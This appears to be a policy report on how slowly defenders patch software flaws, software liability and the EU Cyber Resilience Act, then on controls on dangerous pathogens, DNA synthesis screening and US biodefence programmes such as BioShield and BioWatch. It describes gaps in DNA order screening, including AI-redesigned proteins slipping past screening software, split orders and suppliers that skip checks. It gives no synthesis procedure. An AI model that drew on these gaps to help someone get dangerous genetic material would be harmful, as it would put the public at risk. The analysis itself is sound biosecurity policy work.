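Defenders take much longer to fix flaws. The best-known figures come from the telecommunications company Verizon's annual report, which analyses thousands of break-ins. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Organisations had completely fixed only 26 percent of these, down from 38 percent a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*. The Center for Internet Security adds that the time to fix one fully rose from 32 to 43 days. CyberScoop reports that attackers got in through software flaws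 in 31 percent of the breaches for which Verizon knew the method, up from 20 percent.

The credit-rating agency Moody's found an even longer delay, a median of 87 days, in a different dataset. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, notes that the data date from February 2026, so both attackers and defenders may have sped up since. The estimates vary with what each company counts, but all are far longer than three days.

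The main reason seems to be a growing workload. Qualys, a security company that supplied data to Verizon, counts a flaw once for each machine it affects. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), Abbasi reports that the number of cases in Qualys's records involving flaws on CISA's list rose from 69 million four years ago to 527 million in 2025. Organisations repaired more of them than ever, but 35 percent were still unrepaired after four weeks, up from 27 percent in 2024.

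Abbasi concludes that people have reached the limit of how fast they can patch and should hand more of the work to machines. Qualys sells such systems and would benefit from that change. In its own data, about 45 percent of cases were still open after four weeks in the first of the four years, so organisations had become faster on the whole, despite the setback in 2025. AI is unlikely to explain that setback, because Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws.

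### Did free bug-finding tools help defenders?

Programmers had automatic tools for finding flaws long before language models. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash, which often reveals a mistake. Symbolic execution analyses the paths a program can take to find inputs that would break it. Criminals could download these tools as easily as anyone else.

Kapoor and Narayanan think defenders still gained more than attackers, because they had better access to their own systems and because people working on defence paid for most of the tools' development. Defenders also benefit because a company has to fix a flaw only once to take it away from every attacker, provided its customers install the fix.

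Experience with open-source software supports them. Google's free OSS-Fuzz service, which continuously runs fuzzers on widely used open-source programs, had helped programmers fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by 2023. Nobody knows how many flaws attackers found with the same tools, so the comparison between defenders and attackers is incomplete, but up-to-date programs no longer contain the flaws that were fixed.

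Hospitals, schools and small utilities mostly use software that someone else wrote. A hospital that uses a fuzzer to find flaws in its scanner's software can't fix them, and every flaw that researchers find elsewhere gives its staff another patch to install. People whose phones and browsers update themselves benefit from nearly every discovery, but a hospital that takes three months to install a patch may be worse off after one, because attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw.

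Whether the hospital is worse off overall depends on how many of the flaws attackers would have found anyway. Mandiant's figures suggest that attackers often find flaws first, so keeping the tools secret would probably not have protected the hospital for long. Secrecy would also have left more flaws in the equipment the hospital bought.

According to ASIS International's summary of Verizon's 2025 report, healthcare is a favourite target of extortionists because hospitals need their data urgently in emergencies. Larger organisations can be vulnerable too. About two-thirds of the trusts that WannaCry infected had more staff than the typical trust, and some trusts said that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows to maintain. Moody's also considers organisations with large networks particularly exposed, but expects smaller companies to become more attractive targets as AI makes attacks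 cheaper.

Kapoor and Narayanan want schools, hospitals and power grids to have AI-assisted security tests, and experts to be paid for reporting flaws in those organisations' systems. That would help organisations that don't know their weaknesses. It would do much less for the 88 trusts whose security NHS Digital had already inspected, because they knew about their problems and had not fixed them.

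Manufacturers can sometimes secure a device so that small organisations don't have to. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water company in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controller was connected to the internet and still had its factory password. Staff switched to manual control, and the water remained safe. The company could have changed the password, but the manufacturer could have protected all its customers by requiring them to set a new one before the device would work.

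### Who pays for a flaw

Those who could fix a flaw often lose little if they leave it alone. A company that considers only its own interests will fix a flaw if

c < d × F

where c is the cost of the fix, d is the amount by which it lowers the chance of an attack, and F is the company's own loss from an attack. Society as a whole gains from the fix if

c < d × (F + O)

where O is the loss to everyone else. Suppose that a fix costs £50,000 and lowers the chance of an attack by one percentage point. If an attack would cost the company £1 million and other people £20 million, the fix is worth £210,000 to society but only £10,000 to the company, which will not pay for it.

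The Mirai attacks of 2016 were close to this situation. Criminals took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and home routers that still had their factory passwords, then used the devices to make Twitter, Netflix and other sites unreachable for hours. The owners of the cameras barely noticed, and the makers had already been paid.

Open-source software has a similar problem. In 2014 researchers found a serious flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, a free program that much of the internet used for encryption. Companies worth billions of dollars depended on the program, but each had left the funding to the others, and the project had been receiving only about $2,000 a year in donations.

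About fifty experts discussed the problem at a July 2025 meeting, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises. They thought the benefits of security are often spread widely while individual firms bear the costs. Several said liability had led to real improvements where it existed, and participants also suggested using insurance and government purchasing rules.

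Chip cards show what liability can do. Card networks generally made whichever side had not switched to chips, the bank or the shop, bear the loss when someone paid with a counterfeit card. This rule began in Britain in 2005 and in the United States in October 2015. It worked well partly because a counterfeit payment has a known cost and it is easy to tell who lacked the chip equipment. After a computer break-in, by contrast, the software maker can blame the customer for not installing a patch, and the customer can blame the maker for the flaw.

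Software makers have usually avoided liability through their licence terms. The Biden administration proposed in 2023 to make them responsible for careless security, but Congress has not passed such a law. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new liability rules that treat software as a product. People will be able to claim compensation if defective software injures them or destroys their property or personal files, and a maker can be liable for failing to provide security updates. But only individuals can claim, so a hospital could not use these rules to recover the cost of a week's cancelled appointments.

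Governments can also set mandatory standards. US federal civilian agencies must fix every flaw on CISA's list by a set date, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*. CISA added twelve flaws between 26 October and 4 November 2026 and gave agencies only three days to fix seven of them, as Maldonado (2026) reports in *CISA añade doce fallos explotados en diez días y siete urgentes*. Three of the twelve still had no patch, so agencies could only disconnect those products or protect them some other way.

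Standards for local services have met more resistance. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to check computer security when they inspected water systems. Several states and two water industry associations sued, partly because of the cost to small suppliers, and the agency withdrew the requirement that October, a month before the attack in Aliquippa. Britain put the duty on manufacturers instead. Since April 2024 it has banned the sale of consumer devices that share an easily guessed factory password. Unlike the US requirement, which relied on inspecting each water system, the British rule lets a manufacturer comply once for millions of devices.

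### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act extends the British approach to most products that connect to a network, from baby monitors to computer programs. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and to fix flaws found later. The European Parliament's *Horizontal cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* describes a support period of at least five years, with security updates that install automatically. The Act therefore requires other companies to adopt the changes Microsoft made after the worms. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

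The Act's reporting rules are already in force. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. It must send a final report within 14 days of having a patch or other remedy. The reports go through a single website to national computer security teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Organisations that support open-source software have similar duties if they take part in developing a product, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026).

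Fast reporting should help officials warn likely victims, but it also tells more people about a flaw before anyone can patch it. A spy who got into the reporting system would find a list of working methods for breaking into other computers. The Act lets a national team delay passing on a report in exceptional cases, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. The reporting duty is less than three months old, so it is too early to tell whether it has sped up patches.

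Manufacturers are still finding out what the main requirements will involve. The first European technical standard to support the Act appeared only on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. One critic, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Cyber Resilience Act*, calls the coming rules "extremely heavy" and complains that the five years of free updates start again each time someone buys an app. That could be a serious burden for small developers, and some might stop selling in Europe. But if an app gets no updates, the burden falls on its users, who can't repair it themselves.

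The Act excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules, so it would not have protected the NHS's scanners even if it had applied in Britain in 2017. It also does little for equipment already in use. The reporting duty covers older products, but the duty to provide updates generally applies only to products that reach the market from December 2027. A water company that buys a controller in November 2027 could still be using it in the 2040s, and the Act would not entitle it to security updates.

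## Did controls on pathogens and synthetic DNA keep biological weapons out of reach?

Controls on dangerous germs have made them harder for outsiders to get, but did not prevent the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI attributed to a scientist with authorised access. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult, tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. Japanese law did almost nothing to stop the cult, which failed mainly because its members lacked the skill. The newest control is the screening of orders for custom-made DNA. Screening was voluntary for most of its history, and most suppliers failed the best-known test of it.

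### Who may keep a dangerous germ

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors had to charge him with fraud for lying about his laboratory. The following year Congress told the health department to list the most dangerous germs and toxins, now known as select agents, and to regulate their transfer. From 1997, laboratories had to register if they sent or received a select agent, but not if they only kept what they already had.

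In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The government had no complete register of the laboratories that held anthrax. Within weeks Congress barred several groups of people from possessing select agents, and in June 2002 it required every laboratory that held these agents to register.

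The list now has about 60 entries, including the pathogens that cause anthrax, plague and Ebola, others that threaten livestock or crops, and toxins such as ricin. Registered laboratories must secure their stocks, record who uses them and admit inspectors. Everyone with access must pass an FBI check of criminal, immigration and terrorism records at least every three years. People fail if they are fugitives, use illegal drugs, or have ever been convicted of a serious crime or committed to a mental institution.

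These rules would probably have stopped Harris, but they don't cover every harmful germ. In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill. The commune's medical laboratory had bought the bacteria legally. Salmonella, which hospitals and food laboratories handle every day, is still not a select agent. Many listed germs also occur in nature, so no government can make them as scarce as enriched uranium.

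### The scientist with authorised access

After almost seven years, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent the letters. Ivins researched anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

The FBI had traced the spores to a flask in Ivins's keeping. In 2011 a National Research Council committee agreed that the genetic evidence was consistent with that flask, but concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI also had other evidence, such as records showing that he worked unusual night hours in the laboratory shortly before the letters were posted.

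If the FBI was right, no control on transfers could have prevented the attack, because Ivins did not need to order anything. The check that Congress introduced afterwards would probably have cleared him too, since he had no criminal record. But a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists who later read his medical records found a long history of mental illness that should have disqualified him from holding a security clearance. Since 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous agents have had to assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and to watch for warning signs afterwards. These measures protect better against someone like Ivins, but they rely on colleagues to report one another and on managers to act.

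Vetting can keep out people whose past gives reason for concern, but it can't identify a researcher with a clean record who decides to do harm ten years later. The number of people with access also matters, and it grew after 2001 as the government spent far more on defence against biological weapons. If that number doubles, vetting has to halve the risk from each person to keep the total risk the same.

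### What the rules cost researchers

The rules seem to have made research on select agents more expensive without driving scientists away. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. After 2002, more researchers published on both and more institutions worked together, but each paper took roughly two to five times as much research money.

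The rules probably caused only part of that increase. Government funding rose steeply in the same years, and a laboratory can spend a large grant on buildings, equipment or vaccine development long before it publishes anything. Dias and colleagues also found that authors entered and left the field faster than before, but saw no such change among researchers working on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium not on the list. They could not count the experiments that nobody attempted because of the paperwork.

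### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo shows how far a group can get when the law hardly hinders it. The cult had hundreds of millions of dollars and recruited trained scientists. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax and released the results several times in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill.

Aum Shinrikyo's failure to make effective biological weapons owed little to the law, because Japan did not regulate the possession of such germs until 2007 and the police were reluctant to investigate a registered religion. Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members in prison to find out what had gone wrong for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a Center for a New American Security study. Much of the necessary knowledge was the kind people learn by working beside someone experienced, and the cult had too little of it. Its leaders also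 chose people for their loyalty, and secrecy kept them from asking outsiders for help.

The scarcity of dangerous strains also played a part. Genetic tests later showed that the cult's anthrax was a strain that vets use in vaccines, which does not cause the disease. A more dangerous strain might have made the attacks deadly, although the cult also struggled to spread the anthrax. The case therefore gives governments some reason to guard dangerous strains, even though skill matters too.

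The cult was much more successful with chemical weapons. It killed eight people with the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994, and at least 13 more on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The difficulty of making biological weapons may have encouraged the cult to substitute chemical ones, much as controls on bomb ingredients encouraged substitution.

The difficulty of making biological weapons is a less dependable protection than a law, because no government decides how long it lasts. Laboratory techniques get easier, and work that once required an expert can be ordered as a service. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

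### How a company checks an order for DNA

Biologists no longer need to obtain a germ to work with its genes. They can send a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. In 2006 a journalist from The Guardian bought a fragment of smallpox DNA this way, and the supplier did not realise what it was. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* lists that purchase and the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic flu virus among the events that persuaded people that existing safeguards were inadequate.

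DNA companies had already begun to discuss screening. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* notes that they partly wanted to make sure that any government rules would be sensible. Several of the largest later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common procedure. Combined with more recent standards, which *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares, the checks work roughly as follows:

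1. The customer sends the company the sequence they want.
2. The company verifies the customer's identity, whatever they have ordered.
3. Software compares the sequence with a database of "sequences of concern," meaning stretches of DNA linked to dangerous germs or toxins.
4. If the software finds a match, a specialist decides whether it is a false alarm. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones.
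5. If the match is real, the company checks that the customer belongs to a legitimate organisation and has a legitimate use for the DNA.
6. The company then fills the order or refuses it, and reports suspicious orders to the authorities.

Checking customers matters as much as the screening software, because vaccine researchers often have good reasons to order dangerous sequences. If a company refused every order that matched one, it would block the people who most need the DNA. But a university address shouldn't be enough to get an order approved, since that would repeat the mistake of trusting anyone with the right credentials.

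As with software repairs, the company that pays for screening gets little of the benefit. *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), from the research organisation RAND, points out that firms with thorough checks can be slower and more expensive than competitors that skip them, so customers may go elsewhere.

### How well the checks work

In a test described in 2024, Kevin Esvelt and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus, harmless on their own, from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Some of those 36 belonged to the consortium and had promised to screen orders. The researchers knew how screening works, so the test does not show that suppliers would have missed an amateur who ordered a dangerous gene openly.

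AI has created another problem, because software that looks for known sequences may not recognise a new one with the same function. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested this at Microsoft with screening companies. They used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs, without making any of the proteins.

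One program flagged only 23 percent of the redesigned sequences. The researchers privately told the programs' makers about the weakness, much as security researchers report a software flaw, and worked with them on a fix. Afterwards, the programs caught an average of 72 percent of all the variants and 97 percent of those most likely to work like the original protein. The 23 percent figure is for the worst program and the later figures are averages, so comparing them overstates the typical improvement. The 97 percent figure is the most relevant to safety, because a variant that no longer works poses little danger, but nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have worked.

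Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four repaired screening programs on shorter pieces of redesigned sequences. Two reliably recognised fragments of only 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and updates improved the other two. Horvitz still thinks screeners urgently need additional methods, because AI designs may come to resemble known sequences even less.

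Each repair could protect many DNA companies at once, because they use the same few screening programs. However, the repairs don't help at companies that don't screen orders, and AI makes no difference to a customer who can order from one of those companies.

### The law in late 2026

American officials relied on guidance for many years. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes the health department's 2010 document as the world's first national screening guidance. The document asked companies to check their customers and compare orders with the select agent list. By 2023 scientists could assemble dangerous genomes from smaller pieces, so a revised version covered more sequences. It also asked makers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA in the customer's laboratory, to build in checks, according to *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a page by ASPR, the department's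 preparedness office.

In April 2024 the Biden administration announced a framework requiring federally funded life-science researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* told readers to wait for a new version. The new version was released on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, and will not apply in full until October 2027.

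The new policy is stricter than the 2024 framework, under which companies largely vouched for themselves. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening services and that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years.

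The penalties are much heavier too. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. NTI praises the rules for benchtop machines, which will have to refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised.

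But the policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who receive no federal money. An amateur with bad intentions is unlikely to have a government grant, but may still be screened because many suppliers find it simpler to screen everyone. A supplier with only private customers, however, has little reason to start screening. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a *Science* article, that Esvelt also worries about buyers who split their orders among several suppliers, so that no supplier sees the whole order. In the same summary, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many benchtop machines are already in use and that manufacturers don't have to replace them. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST has enough money for its new duties.

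Congress could close the largest gap. In January, a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced the U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. The House has a similar bill. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI called for mandatory screening in an open letter described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed it, which makes sense because a rule for everyone would stop competitors from undercutting them. Neither bill has passed, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't act before its current term ends in January 2027.

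European Union law does not require screening either. The European Commission has proposed a requirement in its Biotech Act, arguing that different or missing national rules raise costs for companies and weaken prevention. The proposal covers certain high-risk products and benchtop machines, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported that ministers agreed in June 2026 on a directive that is part of the plan. But they were still divided over longer monopolies for drug makers, according to Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026). That dispute could delay the rules on DNA.

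Britain's own screening guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary, but companies must obey export controls. More than 50 countries restrict exports of dangerous genetic material, according to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, and in most places these laws are the main way to punish a careless supplier. But they only apply when a company ships abroad without the right licence, so a sale to a dangerous customer in the same country may be legal.

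RAND estimated what three kinds of screening policy would be worth to the EU over ten years, compared with doing nothing new. The examples in the table are the closest current equivalents of these policies.

| Policy | Example | Estimated net benefit to the EU per year |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | Britain's 2024 guidance | €193 million |
| A condition of public research funding | The US policy of November 2026 | €1.1 billion |
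| A legal duty for all suppliers | The proposed EU Biotech Act | €4.6 billion |

RAND estimates that the benefits of a legal duty would be six times its costs, which implies costs of about €0.9 billion a year. The policy would still break even if the true benefits were only a sixth of the estimate, but that estimate depends on how often biological attacks and accidents would otherwise happen and how many people they would kill, and nobody has good data on either. The ranking of the three policies is more believable than the amounts. A buyer rejected by one supplier can try another, so closing the last gaps may prevent more harm than closing the first ones. Funders of the RAND study included Sentinel Bio, a charity that supports work against biological threats.

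### Restricting what scientists publish

Governments have also tried to restrict knowledge about dangerous germs. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December the US government's biosecurity advisers asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

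The advisers feared that someone might copy the virus, or that it might escape as more laboratories started working on it. Opponents replied that health officials needed the details to spot dangerous changes in wild viruses. The proposal failed largely because nobody could find a practical way to share the details with everyone who had a good reason to see them and no one else. In March 2012 the advisers looked at revised versions and voted for publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within about three months. The Dutch government had meanwhile made Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*.

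The dispute delayed the two papers by about half a year. No attack is known to have used them, but 14 years without a known attack doesn't show that publication was safe or that the advisers worried too much. Wittmann and colleagues later reached a compromise that had not been possible in 2012. They published their main results on AI-designed proteins and left the most sensitive data with a biosecurity organisation, which decides who gets access. This was easier to arrange because fewer people needed the data.

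A government can also stop paying for an experiment, so that there is nothing to publish. In October 2014, after several accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories, the United States paused funding for experiments that could make flu or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more deadly or more contagious. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and had a committee review such projects one at a time instead. The pause gave officials time to write the review rules, but it did not bind privately funded or foreign laboratories.

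The May 2025 order brought back a stricter version. The White House followed it in July 2026 with a policy for all high-risk life-science research. The policy bars federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including ones that could make a germ more contagious or bring back an extinct one, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. National Institutes of Health director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that some categories of research are too risky to pursue, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports.

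Even some scientists who want tighter control dislike the new wording. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of risky flu experiments, told reporters that the policy is so vague that it could be too loose or too strict. About half of the 40 projects that the government had suspended since 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Suspending them probably did little to prevent a pandemic, and it may have held back work on a disease that kills more than a million people a year.

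### Horsepox and the smallpox stocks

The smallpox virus is under stricter controls than any other germ. Doctors eradicated the disease in the 1970s, so the virus no longer occurs in nature, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may hold it. Guarding those laboratories used to seem enough to keep the virus from everyone else.

Noyce, Lederman and Evans (2018) showed that this was no longer true. In *Construction of an infectious horsepox virus vaccine from chemically synthesized DNA fragments*, they reported making horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is not known to harm people, from DNA they had bought. They wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. But if a team could make horsepox without a sample of the virus, a similar team might one day make smallpox without access to either stockpile.

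Critics thought the paper gave useful guidance to anyone planning such an attack but offered little to medicine, because a safer vaccine already existed. David Evans, who led the work, replied that researchers had made the much smaller polio virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, so experts should have expected this result. Advisers to the World Health Organization concluded that the project had not required exceptional skill, money or time. But Evans had studied this family of viruses for decades, and work that seems ordinary in his laboratory may be very hard elsewhere. Aum Shinrikyo's scientists, for example, failed at easier tasks.

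Since 2018, control of smallpox has depended on DNA companies as well as on the guards at two laboratories. The World Health Organization forbids other laboratories to hold more than a fifth of the virus's genome, but DNA suppliers have to detect attempts to order more. Screening would not have stopped the horsepox project, because the customers were well-known virologists with a lawful purpose. It could stop a stranger from obtaining smallpox genes, unless the stranger found a supplier that doesn't screen orders.

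### Why so few attacks prove so little

Nobody is known to have died in a biological attack in the United States since the anthrax letters. The rules that followed may not be the reason, because attacks were also rare before 1997, when an American could legally own plague bacteria. Most terrorists have preferred guns and bombs, which are easier to get and more predictable.

A simple calculation shows how little the quiet years add. Suppose that without the new rules a deadly attack would have happened once every 25 years on average. If attacks occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of none in t years is

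P(none) = e^(−t/25)

The chance of no deaths in the 25 years since 2001 would be 37 percent if the rules did nothing and 61 percent if they halved the rate of attacks. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should now be only about 62 percent confident that the rules halved the rate.

The failed attacks are more informative, although there are few of them. Several people have posted letters containing ricin to American politicians, including Presidents Obama and Trump. The select agent rules cover the purified toxin but not the common plant it comes from, so the senders could get round them, yet none of the letters killed anyone. This suggests that technical difficulty was the main protection in those cases, as it was in Japan. The letters are weaker evidence about more skilled attackers, who could make better use of a dangerous strain, so the controls might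 have stopped them.

Better evidence would come from the attempts that controls interrupt. Under the new American policy, screening services will have to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, in a standard form. Those reports should eventually let the government count attempts to buy dangerous DNA. Most flagged orders will come from scientists doing ordinary work, so investigators will still have to find out how many of the other customers meant harm.

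## How well have vaccines, detectors and stockpiles protected people from biological attack?

Vaccines can protect whole populations, but by official counts about 1.5 million people had died of COVID-19 before regulators authorised the first vaccine. The US programmes designed for deliberate attacks have a weaker record. The national stockpile has helped in several natural outbreaks, but the air detectors may miss an attack, and the 2003 smallpox campaign reached fewer than a tenth of the health workers it was meant to vaccinate. Masks, cleaner air and other measures that work against many germs could provide some of the missing protection.

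### Protecting people instead of buildings

Protecting people from biological attack is harder than protecting a building, which stays in one place and whose owner can guess how an attacker might approach it. A biological attacker can choose from dozens of germs and spread them through air, food or mail. If the disease is contagious, travellers can carry it to cities the attacker never visited. Protection must also be in place before the attack or reach people in the few days between infection and serious illness.

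Contagion gives defenders one advantage. A concrete post outside one office may send a bomber next door, but a person who can't catch a disease can't pass it to the neighbours either. An outbreak shrinks when

R × (1 − p) < 1

where R is the number of people each case would infect without protection, and p is the share of those infections that protection prevents. If R is 3, preventing just over two-thirds of infections is enough, so even an imperfect vaccine can end an outbreak. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so each person needs their own protection against it.

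Vaccines can also encourage substitution. An attacker who knows that a country has plenty of smallpox vaccine can look for a germ that the vaccine doesn't cover.

### Project BioShield

Few companies will develop an anthrax drug they may never sell. The US Congress therefore created Project BioShield in 2004 and set aside $5.6 billion for its first ten years, according to ASPR's *Project BioShield*. The law guarantees a government market for drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and allows unapproved ones to be used in emergencies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* explains.

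The first big purchase failed. The government agreed to pay a small company called VaxGen $877.5 million for a new anthrax vaccine. According to GAO, it ended the contract in December 2006 because VaxGen had missed a deadline. An older vaccine in the stockpile was due to start expiring in 2008.

Later purchases went better. ASPR's *Project BioShield Act at 20 Years* (2024) reports that the programme had spent over $12 billion supporting 39 products. Three already had approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and 22 of the other 36 later gained it. That is a good rate, since most drug candidates fail, though many of these had already passed their early tests.

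FDA approval is weaker evidence that these drugs work in people than it is for most other drugs. Researchers can't infect volunteers with anthrax or smallpox, so the FDA may accept animal studies as evidence that a drug works. It approved the smallpox drug tecovirimat (TPOXX) this way. ASPR credits smallpox antivirals with helping to curb the mpox outbreak that began in 2022, but a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo found in 2024 that mpox patients' sores healed no faster with tecovirimat than with a placebo. The drug might still work against smallpox, especially if patients took it sooner.

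Other products have helped in real emergencies. The stockpile has supplied an Ebola vaccine for outbreaks in Africa and antitoxin for natural cases of botulism. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) describes a patient in Louisiana who had anthrax in 2024. A new laboratory test identified the toxin-producing bacteria in hours instead of days, and the patient recovered after receiving antibiotics and an antibody treatment from the stockpile.

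Even a vaccine that already exists can arrive late. Ethiopia confirmed an outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, on 14 November 2025 and asked the United States for an experimental vaccine a week later. A trial began on 8 December, very quickly by past standards. But the outbreak was ending, and although researchers vaccinated 527 people, there were too few new cases to show whether the vaccine worked.

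### Detectors in the air

BioWatch, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started in 2003, is meant to detect an airborne attack before people fall ill. Air collectors in more than 30 cities draw particles onto filters, and technicians take them to a laboratory to test for the DNA of a handful of germs. The programme has typically cost about $80 million a year.

Its value depends on saving time:

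time to protection = detection + decision + distribution

BioWatch takes 12 to 36 hours to detect a release, and American cities plan to give everyone antibiotics within 48 hours of deciding to do so. Even if officials decided as soon as BioWatch detected the release, the last people would get their pills two and a half to three and a half days after the attack. That would still save many lives after an anthrax release, because most victims take longer than that to fall ill. Without BioWatch, doctors might not recognise the attack until the first patients were dying.

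All this assumes that BioWatch detects the release and that officials believe the alarm. GAO counted 149 times between 2003 and 2014 that BioWatch detected DNA from a germ on its list. None of these detections came from an attack, and some came from bacteria that live naturally in the soil. After so many harmless alarms, a mayor would have good reason to hesitate before giving drugs to a million people.

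It is also unclear how large an attack must be for BioWatch to detect it. DHS tested the system with harmless substitutes for real germs, and GAO concluded in 2015 that officials could not judge whether upgrades were worthwhile without a full account of the uncertainties. DHS's inspector general later found that BioWatch could not detect several known threats and had no equipment in more than half the country, according to Axios' *DHS IG finds holes in U.S. bioterrorism detection system* (2021).

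Attempts to replace BioWatch have failed. DHS cancelled an automatic version in 2014. GAO's *DHS Exploring New Methods to Replace BioWatch* (2021) explains that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust could set off the sensors used in the next project. DHS hoped that software would filter out the false alarms. In tests that HSToday describes, the technology detected a simulated virus in 8 of 168 attempts.

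The *New York Times* reported in November 2026 that officials had cancelled upgrades for lack of money. The defence analyst Al Mauroni adds in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* (2026) that DHS couldn't properly test what companies offered, and that nobody wanted to be blamed for closing BioWatch if an attack followed. Mauroni also objects to judging the country's defences by its air detectors alone. This objection is fair, because a city without detectors can still treat people once doctors recognise the disease.

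DHS is trying again to detect biological attacks. Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*, reports that about 16 detection technologies are being tested in boxes in the New York subway. In November the department also chose eight finalists in a contest for software that can recognise unknown germs. It now considers traditional detection insufficient against engineered germs, according to Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026).

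### Screening the mail

Mail is easier to monitor than city air. Two of the five people killed by the 2001 anthrax letters worked at the Brentwood postal centre in Washington, where sorting machines had squeezed spores out of sealed envelopes. The centre stayed closed for more than two years, and cleaning it cost about $130 million.

The Postal Service afterwards spent hundreds of millions of dollars on protection. At its large processing plants, it installed detectors that sample the air directly above the machines and test it for anthrax about once an hour. A contractor irradiates letters to Congress, the White House and federal agencies in Washington to kill any germs. Separate screening sites away from the main government buildings check the mail for other dangers.

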